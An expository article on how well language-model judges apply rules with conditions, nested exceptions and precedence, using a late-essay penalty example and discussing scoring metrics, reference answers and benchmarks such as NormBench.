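# How reliably language models apply multi-clause rules when grading or adjudicating

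## Conditions, exceptions and precedence in written rules

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that reads and writes ordinary prose. A model judge is a language model used to grade work or decide cases under written criteria. The criteria may come from an exam board, an insurer or a company's code of conduct. Some consist of a single test, but many are multi-clause rules, where the outcome depends on several conditions, exceptions or priorities taken together. A model judge can misapply the rule for marking an essay even if it interprets every sentence of the essay correctly.

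Essay marking is one everyday use of such systems. New Zealand's qualifications authority has used automated scoring since 2025 to help mark a national writing assessment (NZQA, *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*). The software combines machine learning with natural language processing and scores scripts against a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. Human markers check many of the results, especially those near the pass mark. In Singapore, the Education Ministry's tool Markly drafts comments on students' essays, and teachers can edit or reject the comments. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, describes an English teacher in the pilot who uses the comments but leaves the grading function off and grades the finished work unaided.

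Insurers use AI on small claims. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how seven software agents handle a claim such as AUD 250 for food spoiled when a storm cuts the power in Adelaide. Among them, one checks that the policy covers spoilage, one checks that a matching weather event took place, and one looks for signs of fraud. A human then makes the payment decision. People are less involved in Allianz's German pet insurance, where the company fully automated the processing of 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Cases there go to a person when the system is uncertain.

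Companies that run chatbots also use guard models, which are built to flag conversations that break a safety policy. Many guard models learn a fixed list of harms in training, but operators' rules change faster than anyone can retrain a model (*LPG*, 2026), so newer ones read the policy along with the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two such models, which classify single messages or whole chats under whatever policy a developer writes.

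### The parts of a rule

A condition is a statement about the case that someone must find true or false before the rule gives an outcome. The spoiled-food claim has at least three: the policy covers spoilage, a storm took place, and nothing points to fraud. These are joined by "and", so the claim fails if any one of them is false. When conditions are joined by "or", one true condition is enough. A rule that mixes "and" and "or" can be ambiguous. For example, a rule might excuse any student who "is ill or bereaved and has told the tutor". An ill student who told nobody is excused if "has told the tutor" applies only to bereaved students, but not if it applies to ill students too. In a rubric, an atomic criterion asks one yes-or-no question. A compound criterion joins several conditions, or applies only if something else holds ("if the essay quotes a source, does it give the author and the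 page?").

An exception is a clause that stops a general rule from applying when the exception's condition holds. A counter-exception cancels an exception, so the general rule applies again. Exception depth is the number of exceptions nested in this way. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the depth of each passage of law in its benchmark. The depth is 0 for a plain rule, 1 for a rule with a direct exception, and 2 or more when an exception has its own exceptions.

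Precedence determines which of two applicable rules prevails when they give different outcomes. Logicians write r > t to mean that r's conclusion prevails when both rules can fire, as in *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023). In ordinary texts, drafters signal precedence with words such as "always" or "notwithstanding", but many texts contain no signal. Chen and colleagues rank one clause above another only where the wording contains an explicit cue, and can flag the passage as ambiguous where it doesn't.

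### The late-essay rule

Suppose a university department has this rule:

> A late essay loses ten marks unless the student has a medical certificate. A certificate filed late does not count. Bereavement always excuses lateness.

Let L mean that the essay was late, M that the student has a medical certificate, F that the student filed the certificate late, B that the student has had a bereavement, and P that the essay loses ten marks. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The formula grows clause by clause:

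- general rule: P = L
- with the exception: P = L ∧ ¬M
- with the counter-exception: P = L ∧ ¬(M ∧ ¬F)
- with the bereavement clause: P = L ∧ ¬(M ∧ ¬F) ∧ ¬B

The last line gives the whole rule. Marks come off exactly when the essay was late, the student has no certificate filed on time, and there was no bereavement. It can also be written as L ∧ (¬M ∨ F) ∧ ¬B. The word "always" puts ¬B outside the bracket, so a bereavement prevents the deduction regardless of the certificate. The exception depth is 2 because the late-filing clause is an exception to the certificate clause, which is itself an exception to the general rule. The bereavement clause adds no depth because it is a direct exception to the general rule.

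Researchers often study this pattern. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), a paper from a company that builds a rule engine, writes it as "A is required, unless B applies, unless C revokes B, unless D overrides everything" and translates it into ¬[(B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D] ⇒ A. (The letters differ from those above. Here B is the certificate, C the late filing and D the bereavement.) The paper's invented statute on spacecraft crews follows this pattern. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence, but people aged 60 and over are exempt. Orbital missions revoke that exemption, but anyone with 1,000 flight hours is always exempt. Simpson and colleagues call this a three-level chain because they count the final override as a level, but its depth is 2 by the definition used here.

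The late-essay rule has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible cases, because the essay is late or not, the certificate is absent, on time or late, and there was a bereavement or not. The last column of the table shows the marks from a grader who has missed the counter-exception and accepts even late certificates.

| Case | Essay | Certificate | Bereavement | Correct result | Grader who ignores the counter-exception |
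|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on time | absent | no | no deduction | no deduction |
| 2 | on time | absent | yes | no deduction | no deduction |
| 3 | on time | on time | no | no deduction | no deduction |
| 4 | on time | on time | yes | no deduction | no deduction |
| 5 | on time | late | no | no deduction | no deduction |
| 6 | on time | late | yes | no deduction | no deduction |
| 7 | late | absent | no | −10 | −10 |
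| 8 | late | absent | yes | no deduction | no deduction |
| 9 | late | on time | no | no deduction | no deduction |
| 10 | late | on time | yes | no deduction | no deduction |
| 11 | late | late | no | −10 | **no deduction** |
| 12 | late | late | yes | no deduction | no deduction |

The grader is wrong only in case 11, so it scores 11 out of 12, or about 92%. This score overstates how well it applies the rule, because the rule deducts marks in only two of the 12 cases and the grader misses one of them every time it comes up. A grader who never deducts marks would score 10 out of 12.

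Real essays are not spread evenly across the cases in the table either. If five essays in a thousand fall under case 11, the same grader is right 99.5% of the time and gets a perfect score on a test set that contains none of them. Marking each essay three times and taking the majority verdict does not help, because the grader makes the same mistake each time. Testing the grader on two cases that differ in a single fact exposes the mistake. Cases 9 and 11 differ only in the date the student filed the certificate, so a grader who gives both the same result has not applied the counter-exception.

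### Four steps from text to decision

Applying a multi-clause rule takes four steps: finding the relevant clauses, working out what each clause modifies, deciding whether each condition holds on the facts, and combining the results. The grader in the table failed at one of these steps, but a grader can fail at any of them.

Finding the clauses is easy when the whole rule fits in two sentences, but statutes commonly spread exceptions over several articles, as *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing legal software, notes. A student handbook might well keep its bereavement clause in a chapter on welfare, far from the page on deadlines. The 3,000 safety policies in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, average about 20 rules each, and the model has to name every rule that a conversation violates.

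A grader who can quote every clause of a rule may still attach one to the wrong part of it. For example, a grader who takes the bereavement clause to excuse only the late filing of a certificate would get case 12 right, but would wrongly take ten marks from the bereaved student in case 8, who never had a certificate. Chen and colleagues found that models from late 2025 were much better at locating the relevant wording than at attaching it correctly.

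Whoever applies the rule must then decide whether the facts meet each condition. Was the essay late if the upload began at 23:58 and finished at 00:03? Does a pharmacist's note count as a medical certificate? Some of these questions need only a timestamp, while others require judgement about the rule's wording. Chen and colleagues separate these decisions from the rule's logic by writing the rule as a tree. Each leaf is a single condition that is true or false of the case, and the branches show how "and", "or" and the exceptions connect the conditions.

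Once L, M, F and B each have a value, a few lines of code can combine them and give the same answer every time. A model judge that works in prose may not combine them consistently, and it can give the wrong mark even after listing all four facts correctly.

The meaning of a test result depends on which of these steps the test covers. Simpson and colleagues divide errors into retrieval of the source text, formalisation of the rule and execution. They leave out fact-finding, which their benchmark barely requires because the models receive each applicant's details as ready-made fields (age, flight hours, licence). Chen and colleagues' main test supplies a passage of law and asks for its structure, with no case to decide. Good results on either test would not show how well the same model handles a messy file of emails and doctors' letters. Errors can also cancel out. In case 12, a grader who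 overlooks both the counter-exception and the bereavement clause still reaches the correct result.

### Why a new fact can reverse the result

When a rule has exceptions, a decision can be correct on the facts available at the time and still be overturned by a new fact. For example, a tutor takes ten marks off a late essay, then restores them when the student produces a medical certificate. The office points out that the certificate arrived a week after its own deadline, so the tutor takes the marks off again. The tutor then hears of a death in the student's family and restores them for good.

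Reasoning of this kind is defeasible, meaning that new premises can undo a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* contrasts it with deduction, in which a conclusion still follows when premises are added. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the word into legal theory from property law in 1949. According to the encyclopedia, his point was that judges decide on incomplete facts, namely those the two parties present.

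One may object that the formula for the late-essay rule is plain deductive logic, since given all the facts, each of the 12 cases has one answer that nothing can defeat. Some legal philosophers have concluded from this that exceptions are a matter of phrasing, and that "Keep off the grass, unless authorized" means the same as "No unauthorized entry onto the grass". *Allowing for Exceptions*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reviews a book by the legal theorist Luis Duarte d'Almeida, who replies that the difference lies in the burden of proof. Whoever enforces the rule has to show that it applies, and whoever wants to escape it has to show that the exception applies.

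The late-essay rule shows this when a file has a late essay, no certificate and no mention of a bereavement. The formula cannot give a result without a value for B. The tutor still deducts the marks, and restores them if the student later reports a bereavement. Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1980, formalizes this way of reasoning. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) describes a default rule as having a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. One may draw the consequent if the prerequisite follows from what one knows and nothing one knows contradicts a justification. Here the prerequisite is that the essay was late, the justification is that the student has no valid excuse, and the consequent is the loss of ten marks. Instructions for a model judge should therefore specify what to do when the file lacks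 a fact. Otherwise the judge has to guess whether the omission counts against the student or calls for a question.

Defaults raise the problem of precedence again, because applying them in different orders can lead to contradictory conclusions. Some versions of the logic therefore rank them. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for statutes, uses ranked defaults because its designers repeatedly found a general case followed by exceptions in US tax law, other US law and the law of other countries. In the formal system that *CUTECat* describes, two exceptions that apply at the same time produce a conflict error. A literal encoding of the late-essay rule would produce that error in case 10, where a valid certificate and a bereavement both excuse the student. A human marker would have no difficulty with this case, but the programmer would have to rank or merge the two clauses.

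A new rule can change a conclusion, just as a new fact can. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) stresses that a new norm may override or invalidate earlier ones. If a department adds a clause about rail strikes in March, the right answer changes for essays it would have penalised in February. Hart went further and claimed that the exceptions to a legal rule cannot all be stated, a claim Holton takes up in *The Exception Proves the Rule*. The 12 cases above depend on treating the department's list of excuses as complete.

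### Judging a case and obeying a rule

The discussion so far concerns judging someone else's conduct, but a language model may also have to obey a rule itself, as when an operator instructs a chatbot never to recommend a dose of medicine. Obeying a rule and judging by the same rule require different abilities. Someone who has to obey can avoid doubtful cases. A student who hands in every essay two days early complies with the late-essay rule even if they have read only its opening words. The grader has to decide the doubtful cases, and deducting marks in them is as much an error as letting them go. A chatbot's record of obeying a policy is thus weak evidence that the same model could correctly sort other chatbots' transcripts under that policy.

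A transcript under review may also contain many instructions, some of them addressed to an AI system, and a model judge must treat these as evidence rather than follow them. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tested general-purpose models by having them classify conversations under a 14-category policy. To help the models distinguish the conversation from their own instructions, it put the policy in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation) and stated the task both there and in the user's message.

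## What counts as a correct decision and how it is scored

People who call a model judge reliable may mean any of four things: its decisions match a reference answer (the outcome a benchmark treats as correct), match those of human graders, match those of other model judges, or stay the same each time it judges the same case. A judge can have any one of these properties without the other three. The table below uses an essay like the one in case 11. The essay and its certificate both arrived late, so the department's rule deducts ten marks. In each row, the first run of judge A has only the property named on the left.

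| Only property present | Rule's answer | Human marker | Judge A, first run | Judge A, second run | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −10 | no deduction | −10 | no deduction | no deduction |
| Agreement with the human | −10 | no deduction | no deduction | −10 | −10 |
| Agreement with another judge | −10 | −10 | no deduction | −10 | no deduction |
| Consistency over runs | −10 | −10 | no deduction | no deduction | −10 |

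The human marker in the top two rows might be a lenient tutor who has never rejected a certificate. The judge in the second row would suit a department that wants a machine to mark as its tutors do, but not one that wants its written rule applied.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases that a judge decides correctly. Suppose a judge marks 100 late essays, and the rule deducts marks from ten of them:

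| | Judge deducts | Judge does not deduct |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction is correct | 4 | 6 |
| No deduction is correct | 2 | 88 |

The judge is right on 4 + 88 = 92 of the 100 essays, so its accuracy is 92%. A judge that never deducts marks would reach 90%. Balanced accuracy separates the two much better. It averages the shares of true "yes" and true "no" cases judged correctly, which here gives (4/10 + 88/90)/2, or about 69%. The judge that never deducts gets 50%, the same as random guessing would average.

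The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges that looked for policy violations in 1,000 chatbot responses, 83 of which contained one:

| Judge | Violations caught (of 83) | Clean responses passed (of 917) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 (76%) | 784 (85%) | 85% | 81% |
| B | 47 (57%) | 848 (92%) | 90% | 75% |

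Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because they want to compare how often different chatbots break a policy. With an imperfect judge, the measured difference between two chatbots is, on average, the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is the share of violations the judge catches minus the share of clean responses it wrongly flags. If one chatbot breaks the policy ten percentage points more often than another, judge A will on average report a gap of about six points and judge B about five. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked chatbots best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy.

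That argument is weaker when each decision affects a person. Judge A wrongly flags 133 clean responses and judge B only 69, so an operator who suspends an account after every flag could reasonably choose B. Balanced accuracy gives each class half the weight, even if one class is rare, and in this set one missed violation lowers the score as much as 11 false alarms.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers compare graders with each other when no trusted answer exists. Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, since two graders who almost never deduct marks will agree on nearly every essay. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. In the notation of *Judge's Verdict* (2025), κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement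 than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

In each row of the table below, a human and a judge mark the same 100 essays and agree on 92. The top row has the same counts as the accuracy example, with a human marker in place of the rule. In that row, the human deducts marks from 10% of essays and the judge from 6%, so Pₑ = 0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.852.

| Both deduct | Only human deducts | Only judge deducts | Neither deducts | Pₒ | Pₑ | κ |
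|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 88 | 0.92 | 0.852 | 0.46 |
| 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.923 | −0.04 |

The pattern in the bottom row also occurs in practice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports high raw agreement but near-zero or negative coefficients among model judges of safety, and recommends publishing both figures. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose a judge. They argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, and that a rare class can pull kappa towards zero even for a judge that handles that class well. Kappa therefore suits comparisons between two fallible graders, while balanced accuracy suits tests with reliable reference answers. A related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, covers more than two graders, numerical scales and missing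 scores.

### Exact match and the arithmetic of many clauses

Exact match counts a case as right only if every part of the decision is right. *SafePyramid* applies it to each model's list of violated rules. Here is how it works for three transcripts under a policy of 16 rules:

| Transcript | Rules violated | Rules the judge lists | Rules judged correctly | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 5, 9 | 16 of 16 | yes |
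| 2 | 1, 4 | 1, 4, 7 | 15 of 16 | no |
| 3 | 3, 8, 12 | 3, 8 | 15 of 16 | no |

The judge decides 46 of 48 rules correctly, or 96%, but its exact-match score is one in three. *SafePyramid* also reports a softer score, averaged over four thresholds. For a conversation with six violated rules, the loosest threshold allows one missed rule and one wrongly listed rule.

The gap between the two percentages grows with the number of clauses. Suppose a judge decides each of k clauses correctly with probability p, and errors on different clauses are independent. The chance that the whole decision is right is then p^k. With p = 0.95 and k = 16, this is about 0.44. To get 95% of such cases entirely right, the judge would need to be right on about 99.7% of clauses. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same result for chains of reasoning steps and adds an upper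 bound. With an error rate of ε per step, the chance that all N steps are correct is (1 − ε)^N, which is never more than e^(−εN).

The formula gives the chance that every part is right, but the final verdict can be right even when a part is wrong. A judge that establishes each of the four facts in the late-essay rule with 95% accuracy gets all four right in about 81% of cases. But if the essay was on time, the other three facts don't matter, and the judge will reach "no deduction" at least 95% of the time if it combines the facts correctly.

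Errors are also rarely independent. The chance of getting every clause right is the chance of getting clause 1 right, times the chance of getting clause 2 right given success on clause 1, and so on. If a messy file confuses a judge about every clause at once, its errors are concentrated in a few cases and more of the other cases are entirely right. A judge with 95% accuracy on each of 16 clauses can therefore have an exact-match score anywhere from 20% to 95%. The score is 95% if all the errors fall in the same 5% of cases, and 20% if no two errors fall in the same case, because 16 × 5% = 80% of cases then contain an error.

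The value of p can also fall as clauses are added. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) tested the product formula on 2024 models writing text under up to ten instructions. When the success rates came from instructions given one at a time, the formula's prediction for ten instructions was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they were measured with all ten instructions present, it was off by two. In a similar test on writing code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others. These models were writing rather than judging, and none of the instructions conflicted. Still, to use the formula for a rubric, it is safer to measure p with the whole rubric in the judge's prompt.

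### Where reference answers come from

Scoring against a reference answer means assuming that the reference is right. Benchmarks get their reference answers from programs, people or other models, and each source introduces different kinds of error.

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to determine the correct answers to its questions about American bankruptcy law, which lets debtors protect some of their property from creditors. Legal experts translated the federal statutes and those of five states into structured data and labelled over 500 assets with the exemptions that apply to each. A solver then searches the legally valid ways of assigning exemptions for the one that protects the most value. This produced 9,765 questions without anyone working out the answers by hand. The solver applies the encoded rules consistently, but if the experts misread a provision,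 every question that depends on it has a wrong answer. The method also limits what a benchmark can cover. Servantez and colleagues left out provisions that they could not encode and those with subjective standards such as "reasonably necessary", so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles such wording.

Human answers depend on who gives them and how carefully others check them. Simpson and colleagues had an immigration solicitor write the immigration cases in their benchmark. Their lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the expected outcomes for the construction insurance cases, and no insurance professional has validated those. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) checked their labels more carefully. Two groups independently decided whether 2,458 AI outputs each met a given criterion. They agreed on 90.4% (κ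 = 0.808), and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours. Measured against the final labels, the human labellers averaged a balanced accuracy of 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on records of coding work, so a model judge with similar scores is doing about as well as a trained person. However, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that combine several independent conditions, so their labels cover few of the compound criteria that make a rule hard to apply.

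Labeling by a majority vote of models is cheaper. In *SafePyramid*, one model wrote each policy and three others voted on whether the conversation violated each rule. Domain experts who reviewed random samples agreed with the votes over 90% of the time, and the researchers dropped the cases the experts disputed. Label errors also compound across rules, so even small error rates matter. If 1% of rule labels were wrong, independently of one another, a flawless judge would match the whole answer key for a 16-rule policy only 85% of the time.

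A majority vote among models corrects errors only if the models make different ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best single member on 71.8%. On the 319 pairs where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli uses the formula n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) to calculate how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n_eff is about 2.2.

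Stronger models do not seem to escape this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two chatbot answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Neither experiment involved rules with exceptions. If models also share errors when applying such rules, a benchmark labelled by majority vote will score a mistake as correct, and the right decision as wrong, wherever most of the voters make that mistake.

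### Consensus among judges and agreement with people

Agreement among models is also a poor substitute for human judgement. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as the humans did, but their agreement with the humans was only 58% and 66% as high as the humans' agreement with one another. On the one criterion with a verifiable answer, the figure was 88%.

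A natural response to disagreement between judges is to clarify the rubric where they disagree. Han and Kim tested whether this works without new human labels in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026). They used three existing datasets with human ratings: 400 news summaries scored by experts, 1,000 medical conversations that physicians had checked against set criteria, and 360 items of chatbot dialogue. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the summary and dialogue rubrics into smaller criteria, bringing the total to 75 with the 34 existing medical criteria. Five judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) then applied these criteria to a fifth of the data. The editor rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most, up to five and no more than half for each quality being assessed. It was given the disputed items and the judges'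 reasons, and it added examples of clear passes and failures where the data contained them.

The judges scored the remaining data under six versions of each rubric. These included the original, the clarified version, and a control in which the editor rewrote the same number of criteria, drawn at random from those it had not selected. The control was included because adding detail or examples to any criterion might raise agreement. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation began, and the experiment used 129,770 requests to the judges. The table shows the changes with their 95% confidence intervals. Agreement among judges is measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with humans is measured differently for each dataset, so the figures in the last column cannot be compared with one another.

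| Dataset | Judges with one another, clarified minus original | Judges with one another, clarified minus control | Judges with humans, clarified minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chatbot dialogue | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

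On the news summaries, clarifying the criteria raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting random criteria produced almost none of that gain. Clarification did not bring the judges closer to the experts. On the other two datasets, neither alpha nor agreement with humans changed enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set. The fall in agreement with humans on the medical conversations is not significant after correcting for the nine comparisons (p = 0.155). In all three datasets, agreement with humans was slightly higher with the random edits than with the targeted ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

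Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor cannot know which reading of an unclear criterion the human raters had in mind. Suppose five judges are split over whether a pharmacist's note counts as a medical certificate. If the editor writes that it does, all five will agree. But if the department's tutors have always refused such notes, all five will be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses mean.

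The experiment has several limits. Three of the five judges and the editor are Claude models, and the other two judges are small models from other companies. The editor rewrote each criterion only once. Only five of the 34 medical criteria changed, affecting 15% of the medical items, which would dilute any effect there. The human ratings are noisy, all the data is in English, and the judges may have seen the news summaries in training. Han and Kim did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, so a small gain in human agreement remains possible. Most of the criteria concern qualities such as fluency and coherence. An editor might help more with multi-clause rules, by fixing an ambiguous "and" or "or", but the study did not test this.

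### The same answer every time

Rerunning a judge on the same cases is the easiest check because it needs no reference answers. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write software, used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade 30 answers about computer code five times. The judge gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the 510 yes-or-no rubric items. In a separate comparison on 200 gradings, its kappa with human graders was 0.88. If "yes" and "no" were about equally common, the judge disagreed with humans on roughly 6% of items, while its own verdicts varied on under 1%. Most of its disagreements with humans would therefore probably recur in every run. Smaller models can also be consistent. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's judgments agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs.

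Han and Kim found that a consistent judge can still be wrong. Under one of their medical criteria, a response passes only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a trial before the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a response made up entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly wrote that the response asked for more information and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna passed the same response without giving an explanation, so the two judges agreed on the wrong answer. In the main experiment, Haiku ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and its verdicts on the medical conversations were identical in every repeated run.

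## Exceptions to exceptions

Language models usually apply a single exception correctly. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested them on professional rules with documented exceptions. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, the model followed the general rule even though the exception's conditions were met, and in 1.3% it applied the exception even though they were not.

Results conflict for rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that models' scores for attaching clauses correctly were roughly half to two-thirds lower on rules with these counter-exceptions than on plain rules. A month later, Simpson and colleagues reported that some models decided every case correctly under a rule with a counter-exception. Performance depends heavily on whether the model has to work out how the clauses attach or only decide a case, and on whether it can reason in writing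 before answering.

### From a provision to a tree

NormBench, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, contains 2,290 passages of law and policy. Of these, 1,524 are Chinese provisions, 500 are official English translations of Chinese provisions, and 266 are English texts from US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company terms. A model receives a passage and must return its structure as a tree.

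The method first splits the passage into units, each making one separately testable point. Each unit then becomes one or more branches. A branch records the words that trigger the rule, the kind of rule (an obligation or a permission, for example), the conditions joined by "and" or "or", and the effect. Every part must point to exact words in the passage.

An exception's trigger appears twice in the tree, as a condition in the exception's own branch and as an exclusion in the branch that it blocks. No two branches can then apply to the same case, and a program can detect an exception that appears in one place but not the other. The late-essay rule would come out roughly like this:

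| Branch | Conditions | Exclusions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | late essay | medical certificate; bereavement | −10 |
| Certificate | late essay, medical certificate | certificate filed late; bereavement | no deduction |
| Late filing | late essay, certificate filed late | bereavement | −10 |
| Bereavement | late essay, bereavement | none | no deduction |

Depth is the length of the longest chain of exclusions, so the late-essay rule again has a depth of 2.

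A language model drafted the trees, and six annotators with legal training checked and corrected them all. In a sample of 200 drafts, only 80 needed no structural changes. Among drafts for units of depth 2 or more, a quarter passed unchanged.

### What the attachment scores measure

The main score for structure concerns the links in the tree, such as the one that makes "medical certificate" an exclusion from the general rule. It is an F1 score, which equals 2m/(a + b), where a is the number of links the model gives, b is the number in the reference tree and m is the number that match. If a model gives ten links and two of them are among the eight in the reference, it scores 4/18, or 0.22. GPT-5.2 averaged about that on rules without exceptions:

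| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Chen and colleagues contrast these scores with the models' ability to quote. About 79% of the text that GPT-5.2 cited occurs in the provision, but a quotation counts towards that figure even if it comes from the wrong clause. In units that contain an exception, GPT-5.2 recovered 57% of the exceptions' triggers and Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 64%. These models, both from late 2025, thus missed about two in five exceptions, or failed to mark them in the expected words, before they had to decide where to attach them.

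GPT-5.2's score falls from 0.22 on plain rules to 0.07 at depth 2 or more, but stacked exceptions don't account for most of its shortfall. It is already 0.78 short of a perfect score on plain rules, compared with 0.93 at depth 2 or more. GPT-5.2 returned a parse only 84% of the time, and invalid outputs score zero, which explains some of the shortfall but not much. Even if 16% of the plain-rule scores were zeros for this reason, the rest would average only about 0.26.

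The demand for exact wording probably matters more. A link counts only if it joins the right pieces of text, so a model that marks slightly different words from the annotators can lose credit for the link even if it has understood the clause. Another score measures only the outline, meaning which exception blocks which rule. GPT-5.2 scored about as well on the outline at depth 2 or more as at depth 0, and the other two models scored more than twice as high at depth 2 or more as at depth 0. If nesting alone caused the errors, outline scores would probably fall with depth too. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models often draw a plausible hierarchy of exceptions but connect it to the wrong text.

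The reference trees are also less certain for complicated rules. Two annotators working independently on the same complex units initially agreed on the full outline of exceptions in 65.9% of cases, and discussion and adjudication raised this to 86.8%. People who annotated 100 items from scratch still reached a link score of 0.97 against the published trees, so humans who know the conventions can do the task. Some of the gap between 0.97 and 0.22 may reflect knowledge of those conventions rather than understanding of the law. The deepest group is also small. Only 9% of the benchmark's 5,543 units, about 500, contain an explicit exclusion, and only a fraction of those have a counter-exception.

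A further test in the same paper avoids both the reference trees and the exact wording. It compares the tree a model draws for a Chinese provision with the one it draws for the official English translation, ignoring the words and looking only at the structure. A score of 1 would mean that the two always matched:

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
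| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

All three models were less consistent with themselves at depth 2 than at depth 1. This suggests that counter-exceptions pose a separate difficulty, and it is stronger evidence for that than the link scores. It isn't conclusive, because translators sometimes make the phrases that show what a clause modifies less precise. The models also show no common trend beyond depth 2, where cases are rare.

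### Depth or length

Rules with more exceptions are usually longer, so a model that misapplies one might have lost track of a long text rather than misunderstood the exceptions. Many tests can't separate these two causes. Mao and Chen (2026) found in *IFHierBench* that models obeyed nested formatting instructions much less often as the nesting deepened, but deeper nesting generally also means more instructions to obey.

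Chen and colleagues used two controls. They matched units that have about the same length but different depths, and they made pairs of texts by adding one clearly signalled exception without adding much text. The idea works with the late-essay rule too. Each of these versions has 20 words:

- Depth 1: "A late essay loses ten marks unless the student has a medical certificate from a doctor in the same town."
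- Depth 2: "A late essay loses ten marks unless the student has a medical certificate. A certificate filed late does not count."

Chen and colleagues state that nesting depth still mattered once they controlled for length, but they report no scores for the length-matched pairs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) does give figures, but for computer code instead of rules. Each prompt listed one or more one-line functions, such as one that adds 2 to a number, and asked for the result of applying them in sequence. Comment lines kept every prompt the same length. The models could write at most eight tokens (words or pieces of words), so they had almost no room for intermediate steps. They answered 88–100% of questions correctly when the prompt listed one function, at most 52% with four, and at most 15% with eight.

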